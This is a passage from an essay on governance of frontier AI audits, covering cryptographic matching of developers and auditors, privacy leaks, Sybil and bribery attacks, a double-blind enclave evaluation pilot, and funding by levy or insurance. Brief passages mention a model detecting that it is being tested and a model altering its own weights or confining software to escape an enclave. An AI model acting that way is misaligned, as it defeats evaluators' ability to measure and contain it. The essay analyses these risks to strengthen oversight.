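| Zero-knowledge proof | The broker | The broker's secrecy, and that participants check their hashes | That the program gives this result for the hashed entries |
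| Enclave with agreed code | Nobody, unless someone breaks the hardware | The chip maker | The signed fingerprint of the program |
| Enclave with a language model | The same | The chip maker and the model's judgement | The fingerprint and the signed plan |

A zero-knowledge proof suits participants who would trust a broker to keep their secrets but not to make the decision. Most developers probably would not want one body to know all their release plans, which leaves secure multiparty computation and enclaves. An enclave is simpler to build and can handle more complicated rules. But with only tens of participants, secure multiparty computation is fast enough for the conflict checks, so the enclave's speed is not a strong reason to accept its reliance on one manufacturer.

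### How the parts could fit together

No published scheme appears to combine these methods into a complete procedure for assigning AI auditors. The parts exist separately, and a simple combination might look like this:

1. A public agency keeps the register of competent auditors. It publishes the fit scores, the caps and the programs in advance.
2. Developers and auditors publish commitments to their confidential entries, then split the entries among three computers run by organisations with different interests.
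3. The computers check that the entries match the commitments, test every pair for conflicts, dates and capacity, and publish only the list of eligible pairs and the number of systems each auditor can take.
4. A later number from a threshold beacon decides the lottery, and anyone can rerun the draw.
5. If somebody suspects a false entry, the agency can order the participant to open its commitment and can compare the entry with its books.

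In this procedure, no single body sees all the secrets or chooses an auditor. The agency would still have a lot of influence through the register and the fit scores, and it would see some confidential entries when it investigates a complaint.

Publishing the list would also let competitors learn roughly how busy each auditor is, and they might be able to tell from the fit scores that a system needs a biology specialist. The computers could keep all this hidden by holding the lottery on shares as well, but then outsiders could no longer rerun the draw, and the operators would have to supply a zero-knowledge proof that they had followed the rules. The public draw seems better for a first attempt, because developers and auditors who distrust each other could check the result with an ordinary computer.

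## What the result reveals and how participants can cheat

Secure multiparty computation can hide everything that developers and auditors enter, but they must eventually learn whom they will work with, and that result contains clues about the entries even if the protocol has no flaws. The protocol also runs just as well on false entries, so participants can cheat without breaking any encryption.

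### What a single matching gives away

In the three-system example, the developer of system 1 ranked auditor Q first but received P. Because the matching is stable, the developer can infer that Q preferred the developer it was matched with. If the authority publishes the matching, the developer of system 1 can also see that this was the developer of system 2. Better encryption would not prevent this inference, because it requires only the developer's own ranking and the result.

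Participants who get their first choice learn nothing this way. The developers of systems 2 and 3 got theirs, but none of the four auditors did. If the auditors pool what they know, they can work out that developer 2 prefers Q to P, that developer 3 ranks R first, and that developer 1 prefers P to R. Only 6 of the 72 possible combinations of the developers' rankings fit these facts. If the auditors had made the proposals, 36 combinations would have remained.

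### Learning the rankings by repeating the matching

An attacker who can run the matching several times learns much more. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues assume that everyone on one side colludes and knows which procedure computes the matching, and that the honest side submits the same rankings each time. The attackers change their own rankings between runs and compare the results.

If the auditors are the attackers, they can find a developer's first choice by all ranking that developer first. Every stable matching then gives the developer its favourite auditor, because the two would otherwise form a blocking pair. With n participants on each side, the attackers can learn every developer's first choice in n runs, whichever stable procedure the authority uses.

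If the attackers also make the proposals, they can learn the developers' complete rankings in n² runs. To find a developer's second choice, they have its known favourite rank it last and all the other auditors rank it first. The developer is then matched with the auditor it prefers among the others. The attackers find its third choice by having its top two rank it last, and so on.

The attack is weaker if the honest side proposes. When every developer has a different favourite auditor, each is matched with its favourite, and the attackers learn only these first choices. But if all developers rank the auditors the same way, n runs of any stable procedure reveal the full ranking. AI developers could be close to this case if they all prefer the same lenient auditors.

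In the three-system example, two more matchings after the honest one would be enough for the auditors to learn every developer's full ranking, even though developers propose. In the second matching, every auditor eligible for system 1 ranks it first. System 1 gets Q, so its developer's ranking must be Q, P, R. In the third, Q repeats its earlier lie of accepting only system 3 and gets that system, so Q must be developer 3's second choice.

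Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues also tested the attack on records from a university where 31 to 51 students a year had ranked their five favourite projects. With the supervisors as attackers and the students proposing, the researchers recovered the top five choices of most students, and of every student in three of the eight years. The data were only partly real, because the researchers had to invent the rest of each student's ranking and add extra students to make the sides equal. The attack also took hundreds of runs.

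Such an attack on AI audits looks unlikely if matchings take place once or twice a year. Dozens of auditors would have to collude, and rankings would change as new models appeared. A handful of developers could more plausibly collude, and they could learn which auditors try to avoid them. The authority can prevent most of this by running each matching once, without trial runs, and refusing new rankings after participants have seen a result.

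Negotiating without a clearinghouse would be much less private. If developers approach auditors in order of preference, colluding auditors can learn every developer's ranking in one round of negotiations by rejecting everyone and noting the order. The developers would notice, since none of them would have an auditor, but the auditors would already know the rankings.

### Anonymity in a small market

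Replacing names with numbers does little to hide identities when there are so few developers. If the authority announces that a biology specialist will examine "system 7" in March, people in the field can probably guess whose system it is. Even summary statistics can reveal individual results. Suppose the authority reports only that two of the three developers got their first choice. If the developer of system 1 did not get its first choice, it can infer that the other two did.

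A lottery has no rankings to reveal, but its list of eligible pairs can still hint at confidential information. If an auditor with plenty of free staff is missing from one developer's list, and the two have no known connection, competitors may suspect a secret partnership.

Differential privacy is a strict standard for limiting such inferences. It requires that changing one participant's entry change the probability of any result by only a small factor. *Private Matchings and Allocations* (2013) proves that this limits how good a matching can be. The proofs work by turning a database of private zeros and ones into a market, computing a private matching for it, and guessing the database from the result. If the matching were too accurate, the guess would be better than differential privacy allows.

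Strict conflict rules have the same problem. If a secret shareholding disqualifies an auditor from auditing a system, the probability of matching the two must be zero. Differential privacy in its strictest form would then require that probability to be zero even without the shareholding, so the auditor could never audit the system. A mechanism that enforces the rule but allows the match when there is no shareholding must therefore leak some information about the shareholding.

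Delayed publication is more practical. The authority could tell each developer and auditor only about their own assignments, and log a fingerprint of the complete list and result. It would publish the list and result after the systems are released, when their release dates are no longer secret. Outsiders could still check the draw, but they would have to wait months. With partial publication, the authority could name the developer and auditor immediately but leave out the system, dates and specialties.

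Neither measure stops developer 1 from learning that Q preferred someone else. A delay of a few months is also too short to protect a partnership that is meant to stay secret for years. The authority could permanently withhold those parts of the list from the public and let an independent inspector check them.

### False declarations

An auditor can claim skills it does not have or omit a shareholding from its declaration, and inspections are the main way to catch either. If inspectors opened a random fifth of all declarations each year, a false one would have a 51% chance of escaping detection for three years. The penalty must therefore be much larger than the gain from cheating. Inspectors should use public randomness to select which declarations they open, so that they cannot spare their friends.

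Developers can also lie about which specialties their systems need. A developer that leaves biology off its list will keep biology auditors away. The authority could prevent this by setting a minimum list of specialties for all frontier systems.

A developer could also invent conflicts of interest. If it lists dozens of large companies as confidential partners, any auditor that owns shares in one of them becomes ineligible. A private check makes this trick harder to notice, because nobody learns why a pair is ineligible. The computers could count the exclusions each developer causes and report unusually high numbers to the agency, which could then ask for the partnership contracts.

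### One owner behind several auditors

In the earlier draw among five eligible auditors, the lenient one had a 1 in 5 chance of getting the system. If its owner registers two more firms, the chance that one of the three gets the system is 3 in 7, or 43%. Capping the probability of each pairing of auditor and system does not solve this, because with a cap of one half, two firms with the same owner could together be certain of getting the system. The cap must apply to all of an owner's firms combined, which requires finding out who owns each firm.

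In a Sybil attack, as computer scientists call it, one participant uses several identities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that this is always possible without a logically centralised authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate such attacks. About half of the papers the survey covers either recommended certification or offered no solution. But Douceur, according to the survey, gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate.

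Both works are about networks where strangers can create new identities in seconds. An AI auditor needs staff, and most people in the field would notice an unfamiliar organisation. The more likely problem is a consultancy with several licensed subsidiaries, or an investor with stakes in several auditors. Company registers and questions about ownership should reveal most such cases.

Another approach is to design rules that make false names unprofitable. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) studies this for auctions in which a buyer needs several sellers. A seller may pretend to be several firms, or bid under different names for the parts it owns. The paper proves that any auction that removes the incentive to do this can, in the worst case, cost the buyer roughly 2ⁿ times a benchmark price, where n is the number of parts on offer, or about a thousand times for ten parts.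 A price ceiling limits the cost, but the buyer may then be unable to hire a team. In AI audits, flat fees would avoid the overpayment, but an auditor could still improve its odds in a lottery by entering under several names. Checking who owns a few dozen auditors is almost certainly cheaper than designing rules that make ownership irrelevant.

### Guessing entries in a private conflict check

An auditor can use a conflict check to spy on a developer. If the check shows the auditor which companies are on both lists, the auditor could enter 1,000 plausible names instead of its 20 real holdings and learn which of them are the developer's confidential partners.

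Finding a partner takes longer if the result reveals only whether the pair is eligible. The auditor can enter half of the 1,000 names and see whether it becomes ineligible. If it does, at least one partner is in that half. Otherwise, it tries the other half. By halving the group each time, the auditor can find a partner in about ten checks. That would take five years at two checks a year, but perhaps only an afternoon if auditors could correct their entries and try again at will.

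The authority should therefore allow one check per round and limit the length of the lists. It could also accept only holdings that a bank or share registry has digitally signed, which would prevent auditors from inventing them. An auditor could still buy a few shares to test a guess, but would risk losing the assignment.

### Operators who collude

Collusion between the operators of the computers is especially hard to detect. A check may catch an operator who alters a calculation, but two operators who copy and combine their shares leave no trace in the protocol. If each of three operators had a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, at least two would be corrupt 2.8% of the time and all three 0.1% of the time. By these figures, a protocol that needs all three shares to recover an entry is much safer, but the operators' risks are unlikely to be independent. Operators should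 delete their shares soon after the matching, although nobody can prove that they kept no copies.

### Missing and contradictory messages

Some participants might stop responding or tell different people different things. If developers and auditors run the matching among themselves, an auditor could promise to work for two developers at once.

*Byzantine Stable Matching* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2025) works out how many dishonest participants such a market can tolerate. "Byzantine" participants may break the rules in any way. A protocol succeeds if every honest participant settles on a partner or on nobody, honest participants agree on who works with whom, no two of them claim the same partner, and no two of them form a blocking pair. The number of dishonest participants a protocol can tolerate depends on who can communicate and on whether participants sign their messages digitally.

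| Who can exchange messages | Guaranteed without signatures if | Guaranteed with signatures if |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Fewer than a third are dishonest on at least one side | Always |
| Everyone, except developers with each other | Fewer than a third are dishonest on at least one side, and fewer than half of the auditors are | At least one auditor is honest, or fewer than a third of developers are dishonest |
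| Only developers with auditors | Fewer than a third are dishonest on at least one side, and fewer than half on each side | Both sides have an honest participant, or fewer than a third are dishonest on at least one side |

With three developers and three auditors, one dishonest developer and one dishonest auditor can together defeat any protocol that doesn't use signatures. The dishonest auditor tells the two honest developers different stories, and the dishonest developer confirms both. Each honest developer may then believe that it alone is matched with the auditor, and neither can prove who told it what.

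Signatures solve this because anyone who receives two contradictory messages can show them to the others. If everyone can communicate, participants pass on signed rankings until all honest participants hold identical copies. They then replace any missing ranking with a default and each run deferred acceptance on their own computer, so they all get the same matching.

For their guarantee, Constantinescu and colleagues assume equal numbers on both sides, complete rankings and messages that arrive within a known time. The time limit is easy to meet if participants have a day to reply. Their protocols let participants see one another's rankings. A dishonest participant can still submit a false ranking, as long as it sends the same one to everyone.

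A public log of signed entries would do the same job more simply, as long as its operator shows everyone the same version. An auditor that misses the deadline for its entry can go without work in that round. But if a developer doesn't submit its list of partners, the computers should not treat it as having none, because it could then hide its partners by not submitting the list.

### Staking and voting

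Some proposals would rely on financial incentives instead of accreditation. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that audits the written reasoning of AI models. Computer programs, language models and human experts each check segments of the reasoning. Auditors join by depositing tokens, called a stake, and those with larger stakes are more likely to be selected for a committee. Committee members commit to their votes before revealing them. A segment passes if members with about two thirds of the committee's stake approve it. Those who vote with the consensus earn a reward, and the others may lose part of their stake.

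Staking protects against duplicate identities, because an auditor that divides its stake among ten names has no better chance of selection than before. But it also makes influence depend on wealth, and a developer with billions in revenue could easily outbid a field of small nonprofits. Huang and colleagues mention limiting the size of each stake, but that would make false names useful again, because a rich participant could spread its tokens over several of them. Enforcing the limit would require someone who knows who owns each stake.

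The voting rule has a more serious weakness, because it counts a vote as correct if it agrees with the consensus. In the paper's adjusted numerical example, a member earns 6 units for voting with the others and loses between 2.8 and 4 on average for voting against them. An auditor who finds a danger that everyone else missed therefore loses money by reporting it.

The rule also makes bribery cheap. A developer could publicly promise 11 units to every member who votes "pass" and ends up in the minority. Voting "pass" then pays more on average, whatever the others do. If everyone believes the promise and votes "pass", the segment passes and the developer pays nothing. Hiding the votes does not prevent this, because members later reveal them and the developer can see who complied.

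Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how often the network rejects sound reasoning. The proof does not cover approving something dangerous, which is the worse mistake in a safety audit. One of their examples is wrong. With five human auditors, a 30% error rate and 10% dishonest members, they calculate that 84.7% of sound segments pass, but their own formula gives 39%. Under the same assumptions, about 7% of flawed segments would pass. This rises to 20% if 30% of the members are dishonest, a share that Huang and colleagues say the network can tolerate. All these figures assume that auditors make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for language models with similar training.

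TRUST reached 72.4% accuracy on several benchmarks and did better than the methods it was compared with. Those benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check than in most safety audits. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that an auditor who sees only fragments may miss errors that span several of them.

The most useful part of the design for AI audits is the "honeypot", a test case whose answer the organisers already know. Honeypots let the organisers judge auditors against the correct answer instead of the majority's, much as the back-checks did in Gujarat. But someone trustworthy has to write the test cases and keep them secret. TRUST also requires checks on the credentials of its human experts, so even this network needs some form of accreditation.

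### What still depends on an accrediting body

Most of the remaining work consists of checking facts that no computer in the protocol can observe.

| Form of cheating | What the protocol can do | What the accrediting body must do |
|---|---|---|
| False declarations | Prevent later changes to an entry | Inspect records, test skills and punish lies |
| Duplicate identities | Apply one cap to each registered owner | Find out who owns each auditor |
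| Guessed entries | Limit the number of entries and checks | Confirm that the entries are real |
| Colluding operators | Require more of them to collude | Choose operators with different interests |
| Contradictory messages | Expose them through signatures | Confirm whose signature is whose |
| Voting with the majority | Hide votes until all are in | Supply test cases with known answers |

Contradictory messages need the least supervision, because the body only has to confirm each participant's signature once. False declarations and hidden ownership need the most. The body needs the legal power to demand records from developers as well as auditors to deal with them.

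## Keeping the model and the tests private once a pair is matched

A developer and an auditor have secrets from each other when an audit begins, and the fear of losing them affects which pairs are possible. A developer will refuse an auditor it does not trust with its model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run a copy. An auditor may avoid a developer that could train future models on the auditor's tests, since a good score means little if the model was trained on the questions.

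In the three-system example, suppose the audits require developers to hand over their weights, and R's computer security is too weak for that. Without R, the best full matching assigns P to system 1, Q to system 2 and S to system 3, and the total fit falls from 22 to 19. If Q also refuses to expose its tests to the developer of system 2, the only full matching left assigns Q to system 1, P to system 2 and S to system 3, with a total fit of 17, so a lottery would have no alternatives to choose from. Neither restriction is related to the auditor's skill, so a way of protecting both sides' secrets could make good pairs possible again.

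### The mutual privacy problem

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses sets to define the problem. I_M is everything the developer knows, and I_E is everything the auditor knows.

- P_M is the part of I_M that the developer wants to hide from the auditor, and P_E is the part of I_E that the auditor wants to hide from the developer.
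- R_E is the part of I_M that the auditor needs for the audit, and R_M is the part of I_E that the developer needs.

They have a mutual privacy problem if both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something the other wants to hide. If a developer publishes its weights, the problem mostly disappears, because the auditor can download the model and test it in private.

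| Information | Who wants to hide it, and why | Why the other side needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and internal activity | The developer, because they are expensive to produce and dangerous if stolen | They allow stronger methods than prompting |
| Architecture and training methods | The developer, because rivals could copy them | They help to explain the behaviour an auditor observes |
| Training data | The developer, because of trade secrets, personal data and copyright claims | They show whether the model had already seen a similar problem |
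| Exact model version | The developer, which may do better by testing one version and selling another | It shows whether the results apply to the product |
| Test questions and scoring | The auditor, because the developer could train for them and some contain dangerous information | The developer wants to know that the auditor is staying within agreed limits |

Training data can change what a result means. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this is less impressive if the training data included many TikZ drawings of animals that people had posted online.

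The danger of revealing test methods has been compared to the Volkswagen scandal. The company's cars detected emissions tests from clues such as the steering wheel's position, and ran their pollution controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer would not need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

The last row of the table differs from the others because the developer needs assurance that the auditor is behaving properly, not the questions themselves. Technology can sometimes provide that assurance without revealing the questions.

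Most outside tests do not try to keep both the model and the tests private. The auditor sends its prompts to the developer's own servers, where the developer could record them. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep records, but an auditor has no obvious way to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore gave OpenAI's o3 model only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with the US government's AI testing centre, also kept its questions private. Its head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

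Bucknall and colleagues consider using a neutral intermediary that sees everything. This could solve the problem, but the intermediary would be another broker that holds everyone's secrets.

### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an attempt to do without such an intermediary. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Google model in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. The other participants were OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software; AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audit standards; MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks; and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

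Both tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI ran prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate. These prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute then used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

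The tests ran inside an enclave, the sealed part of a processor described earlier, on a Google Cloud machine with an NVIDIA H100 chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the participants' joint technical report, set out seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor prepares its prompts and the code for the evaluation.
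2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but gets no other privileges.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and compare it with the one they expect.
4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model or the tests, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Both upload their real code and secret material. They may black out sensitive parts of the code.
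6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only permitted functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses to their prompts.

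The participants have not shown how much computing or money it takes to keep the model and the tests private. Trask and colleagues say the extra computing is under 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the pilot. They published no scores, prompt counts, prices or running times.

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a smaller trial from 2024 that gives some idea of the delay. OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

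The 2026 participants also found legal agreements and code review to be the main bottleneck. An auditor with only four days, like SecureBio with Astra, could easily lose most of them to these steps. Developers and auditors could save time by agreeing on standard contracts and code before they are matched.

### How much the pilot proves

The pilot shows that a developer and an outside evaluator can test a commercial model without revealing their secrets to each other. It is less certain how well the pilot protected the evaluators' prompts, because the evaluators had to trust Google in several ways.

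Most importantly, AVERI could not inspect all the code, so the check in the sixth step was incomplete. Gemini depends on Google's own software, and rewriting it with public components would have taken too much work. Trask and colleagues warn that code that outsiders cannot inspect might copy a user's data out of an enclave. They told AVERI about the gap, and AVERI accepted it.

Google also ran the cloud service that hosted the enclave, and signed and verified the report stating which software the enclave was running. Enclaves are supposed to protect users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Usually neither is a party to the test, but in the pilot the cloud provider and the developer belonged to the same company. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys.

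None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. It had little to gain by cheating in a public demonstration of a small model, but a developer might have much more to gain if a bad result could block the release of its best model. A host that belongs to neither side would help, such as Microsoft's cloud in the 2024 trial. But Google might hesitate to put its most valuable weights, even encrypted, on a rival's machines.

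The evidence also comes entirely from the participants. The technical report's first author works with both Google and OpenMined, and Google was an early funder of OpenMined. But the report also has co-authors from AVERI and the Singapore institute, and it discloses the main weaknesses. An attempt by an independent security team to steal the prompts would provide better evidence.

Model size is another limit. The participants call Flash Lite "frontier class", but it ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. *LLMs in Cloud*, a 2026 survey, mentions tests of enclaves with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Clusters of enclaves also create new ways for information to leak, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model works. The 2024 team thought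 this needed more research.

Even a perfect enclave would hide the test only from the developer, not from the model, which still receives the prompts and might detect that it is being tested. The enclave also wouldn't prove that customers get the same model. It could record a fingerprint of the tested weights, but someone would have to compare this with the version on the developer's servers, where safeguards and other software also affect behaviour.

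### What deeper audits need

The pilot covered only prompts and responses. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that auditors must look inside models to find risks that such tests miss. But according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, independent auditors typically have access only to public connections and rarely see training data, code or documentation.

Some of this work could be done in an enclave. An enclave works when the auditor needs a result computed from a secret, such as a score, but not when a person has to examine the secret itself.

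| What the auditor needs | Whether an enclave could supply it | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Yes | An auditor could use them to work out parts of the model's design |
| The model's internal activity | Probably, if approved code releases only summaries | Exploring freely when every new program needs approval |
| A version without safeguards | Yes, if the developer loads it | Knowing that it is the right version |
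| Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further | In principle, with more memory and computing power | Agreeing on the training code, and keeping the altered model inside |
| Training data | Searches for particular items, but no free browsing | Knowing that the developer supplied all the data |
| Internal documents | Narrow questions that a program can answer | Judging context, and noticing that a document is missing |
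| Staff interviews and site visits | No | Everything |

Auditors can fine-tune a model to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and can examine its internal activity to help detect lies. Developers might be more willing to allow both inside an enclave, although the pilot tested neither. Exploratory work would be slow, because an auditor that found something odd would need the developer's approval before running new code. The auditor and developer could instead approve a general set of tools in advance.

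An enclave could host much of the testing for an audit at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), but it could not replace the documents and interviews that AAL-2 requires. For AAL-2 audits, developers would still have to give outsiders access and rely on contracts and supervision.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models with advanced hacking skills. If a model altered its own weights or the software confining it, they suggest, the fingerprint would no longer match and the run would stop. This looks too optimistic. In their description, the chip takes fingerprints as the software loads, and they warn that someone with access could change the code after the enclave has issued its fingerprint. Detecting such changes by a model would require repeated checks during the test.

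Keeping tests secret also makes it harder for the developer to help the auditors. After METR, then called ARC, audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can provide most of this help by giving auditors more access and information, although the auditors may then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. Mock tests are a compromise, because the developer's engineers can suggest improvements to them without seeing the real questions.

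### Which exclusions an enclave could lift

R's weak security would no longer matter much for tests that an enclave can host, because R would never hold the weights. Q could test system 2 without exposing its questions, if it trusted the host and could inspect the code. All seven full matchings in the example would be possible again, with a best total of 22.

An enclave would also make it harder for developers to use security as a pretext for avoiding a strict auditor. A developer can currently say that it does not trust the auditor with its weights, and an outsider can hardly prove otherwise. If the weights never leave the enclave, the authority could reject this objection for prompted tests and accept it only for work that requires deeper access. It could even give the tests to the best specialist and the internal review to an auditor with better security, though this would require more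 auditors.

The worry about auditors who work for rival developers would shrink but not disappear. An auditor could not carry one company's weights to another, but its staff would still remember the results and anything they had read or heard on site. Legal limits on who may see sensitive material would still apply to the model's answers.

Enclaves would not remove the other exclusions. An unskilled auditor can run a poor test in an enclave as easily as anywhere else, and busy specialists would have even less time because they would also need to review code.

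Keeping the tests secret would make financial conflicts more of a concern. If R owned shares in a developer, it could choose easy questions or judge the answers generously, and the secrecy would hide this. The accrediting body's inspections should cover the secret questions and scores too, and a second auditor could repeat part of the test in the same enclave.

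## Payment, refusal and replacement

An enclave can hide a developer's weights from its auditor, but the developer still has to load them and could refuse. The developer can also withhold the auditor's fee, keep knowledgeable staff out of meetings, or object to every auditor the lottery picks until it gets a friendly one. If it can do these things without penalty, it regains much of the control it lost when auditors were assigned by lottery.

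### Who pays the auditor

| Source of the money | Who would pick the auditor | Whom the auditor must still please |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | The developer, unless the law says otherwise | The developer |
| Fixed fee from a pooled levy | The fund's staff or a lottery | The fund's staff, and the developers as a group |
| Public funds | An agency or a lottery | Whoever sets the agency's budget |
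| Fee from an insurer | The insurer | The insurer, which wants to keep the developer as a customer |

A developer that pays its auditor directly can influence it by disputing invoices or hinting at extra work, even when a lottery picks the auditor. An authority could limit this by making the developer deposit the whole fee before the draw.

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press a pooled fund that would both select and pay the auditors, like the clearinghouse described earlier. Leading companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million by their estimate. Even the lower figure would probably cover an AAL-3 audit, which costs several million dollars a year.

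The contributions would rise with the industry's spending. The Tech Trenches blog post *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* puts the four largest cloud companies' planned spending for 2026 at roughly $725 billion. If all of that counted, a 0.05% levy would raise about $360 million. But a developer that rents its computing power might report little capital spending and owe almost nothing, so the levy should cover rented computing too.

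The plan would stop a developer from cutting its own auditor's fee, but developers could still influence the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, to provide the initial funding. Industry would also advise the nonprofit that runs the fund and help write the criteria for auditors. If contributions were voluntary, a large contributor could threaten to leave.

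Developers also have a common interest in short, cheap audits. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry. His model is FINRA, which polices American brokerages and collected $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from them in 2024. The blog Tech Trenches, a hostile critic, cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who found only eighteen investment bankers among the people FINRA disciplined from 2008 to 2013. None had broken rules while advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. So few cases could also mean that there was little misconduct. Still, it seems wise for a legislature, rather than the companies that pay the levy, to set the amount.

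Public funding would end the auditors' financial dependence on developers. But a government may cut the budget after an embarrassing report, and it may want its own country's developers to stay ahead. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed several years in advance avoids the worst of both problems, as long as a lottery picks the auditors.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

The law professor Gabriel Weil would replace paid verifiers with insurers. Under his proposal, published in AI Frontiers, developers would have to carry liability insurance for the harm their systems cause to others. The insurer would examine the developer itself or hire an independent evaluator, and would pay the claims if the examination missed a danger.

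The insurance policy would cover the whole company and run for a year. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to be open. The government would only have to set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay.

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which Weil argues works because their customers are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. But much of the harm from AI could fall on people who never bought anything from the developer.

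The proposal depends on how much of a loss the insurer would bear. Suppose a catastrophe would cost L, the policy pays at most K, and a better audit costs A and lowers the probability of the catastrophe by Δ. The audit saves the insurer money only if

Δ × min(L, K) > A

According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. With that limit, a $1 million audit must lower the probability of a full payout by at least two percentage points to pay for itself. If the insurer had to cover a $10 billion loss in full, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough. Coverage in the billions does not exist, according to the head of one AI insurer, although the largest developers would be willing to buy it.

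Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer has nothing more to lose once a catastrophe is large enough to bankrupt it. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American law does for nuclear reactors. Public oversight would remain for the risks that premiums do not reflect.

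Insurance also creates a conflict of interest that Weil's article treats too lightly, because the developer would choose the insurer and the insurer would choose the auditor. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that many cyber insurers relied on questionnaires instead of more accurate checks because they feared losing customers to competitors. They often set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, which gave companies little reason to improve their security. Weil would reply that an insurer that charges too little loses money, as some did when ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020. But cyber insurers learned this from many claims, and insurers of frontier AI may see very few before a disaster.

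Schwarcz and Wolff also found that the lawyers insurers send to oversee an investigation sometimes do not want a record of which safeguards were in place, because someone could use it in court. An auditor hired by the insurer after an incident like the Hugging Face attack could face pressure not to create such a record. An insurer with several developers as customers would also know all their release plans, which would make it another central broker.

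A law that shields developers from lawsuits would weaken this arrangement. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. Insurers seem more useful for reading audit reports than for hiring auditors. A lottery could pick the auditor, a levy could pay for the audit, and the insurer could use the report to set the developer's premium.

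### What happens when developers can bid

The matching procedures described earlier assume that nobody can pay extra for a preferred partner. If auditors could set their own prices, a developer that did not get its first-choice auditor under deferred acceptance could offer that auditor more money to switch.

Suppose Q is lenient in the three-system example and the other auditors are equally strict. A report from Q is worth an extra $2 million to the developer of system 1, $5 million to the developer of system 2 and $20 million to the developer of system 3. Developer 3 gets Q by paying slightly more than $5 million above the normal fee, the point at which developer 2 stops bidding. System 2 then gets P and system 1 gets R.

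The developer with the most to hide would probably pay the most for a lenient report, so bidding would tend to match the most lenient auditor with the most dangerous system. Strict auditors would also see from the bids that they could earn $5 million more by becoming lenient. Under fixed fees, a lenient auditor might get more work but could not charge more for each audit.

Some AI audits take weeks and others take years, so a single flat fee would not suit them. The authority could publish a fee for each assurance level and specialty before the draw. If there were too few biology auditors, it could raise the fee for all biology audits, which would attract newcomers without letting any developer bid for a particular auditor. The rules would also have to ban side payments such as consulting contracts, and every auditor would need the same allowance of computing power.

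### Striking names from a list

Two parties who distrust each other can choose a third party without a broker. Unions and employers often have to agree on an arbitrator, a private judge for their dispute. In alternate striking, they take turns crossing names off a list until one is left. With five names, each side strikes two. If one side ranks the candidates from A to E and the other from E to A, they end up with C, each side's third choice.

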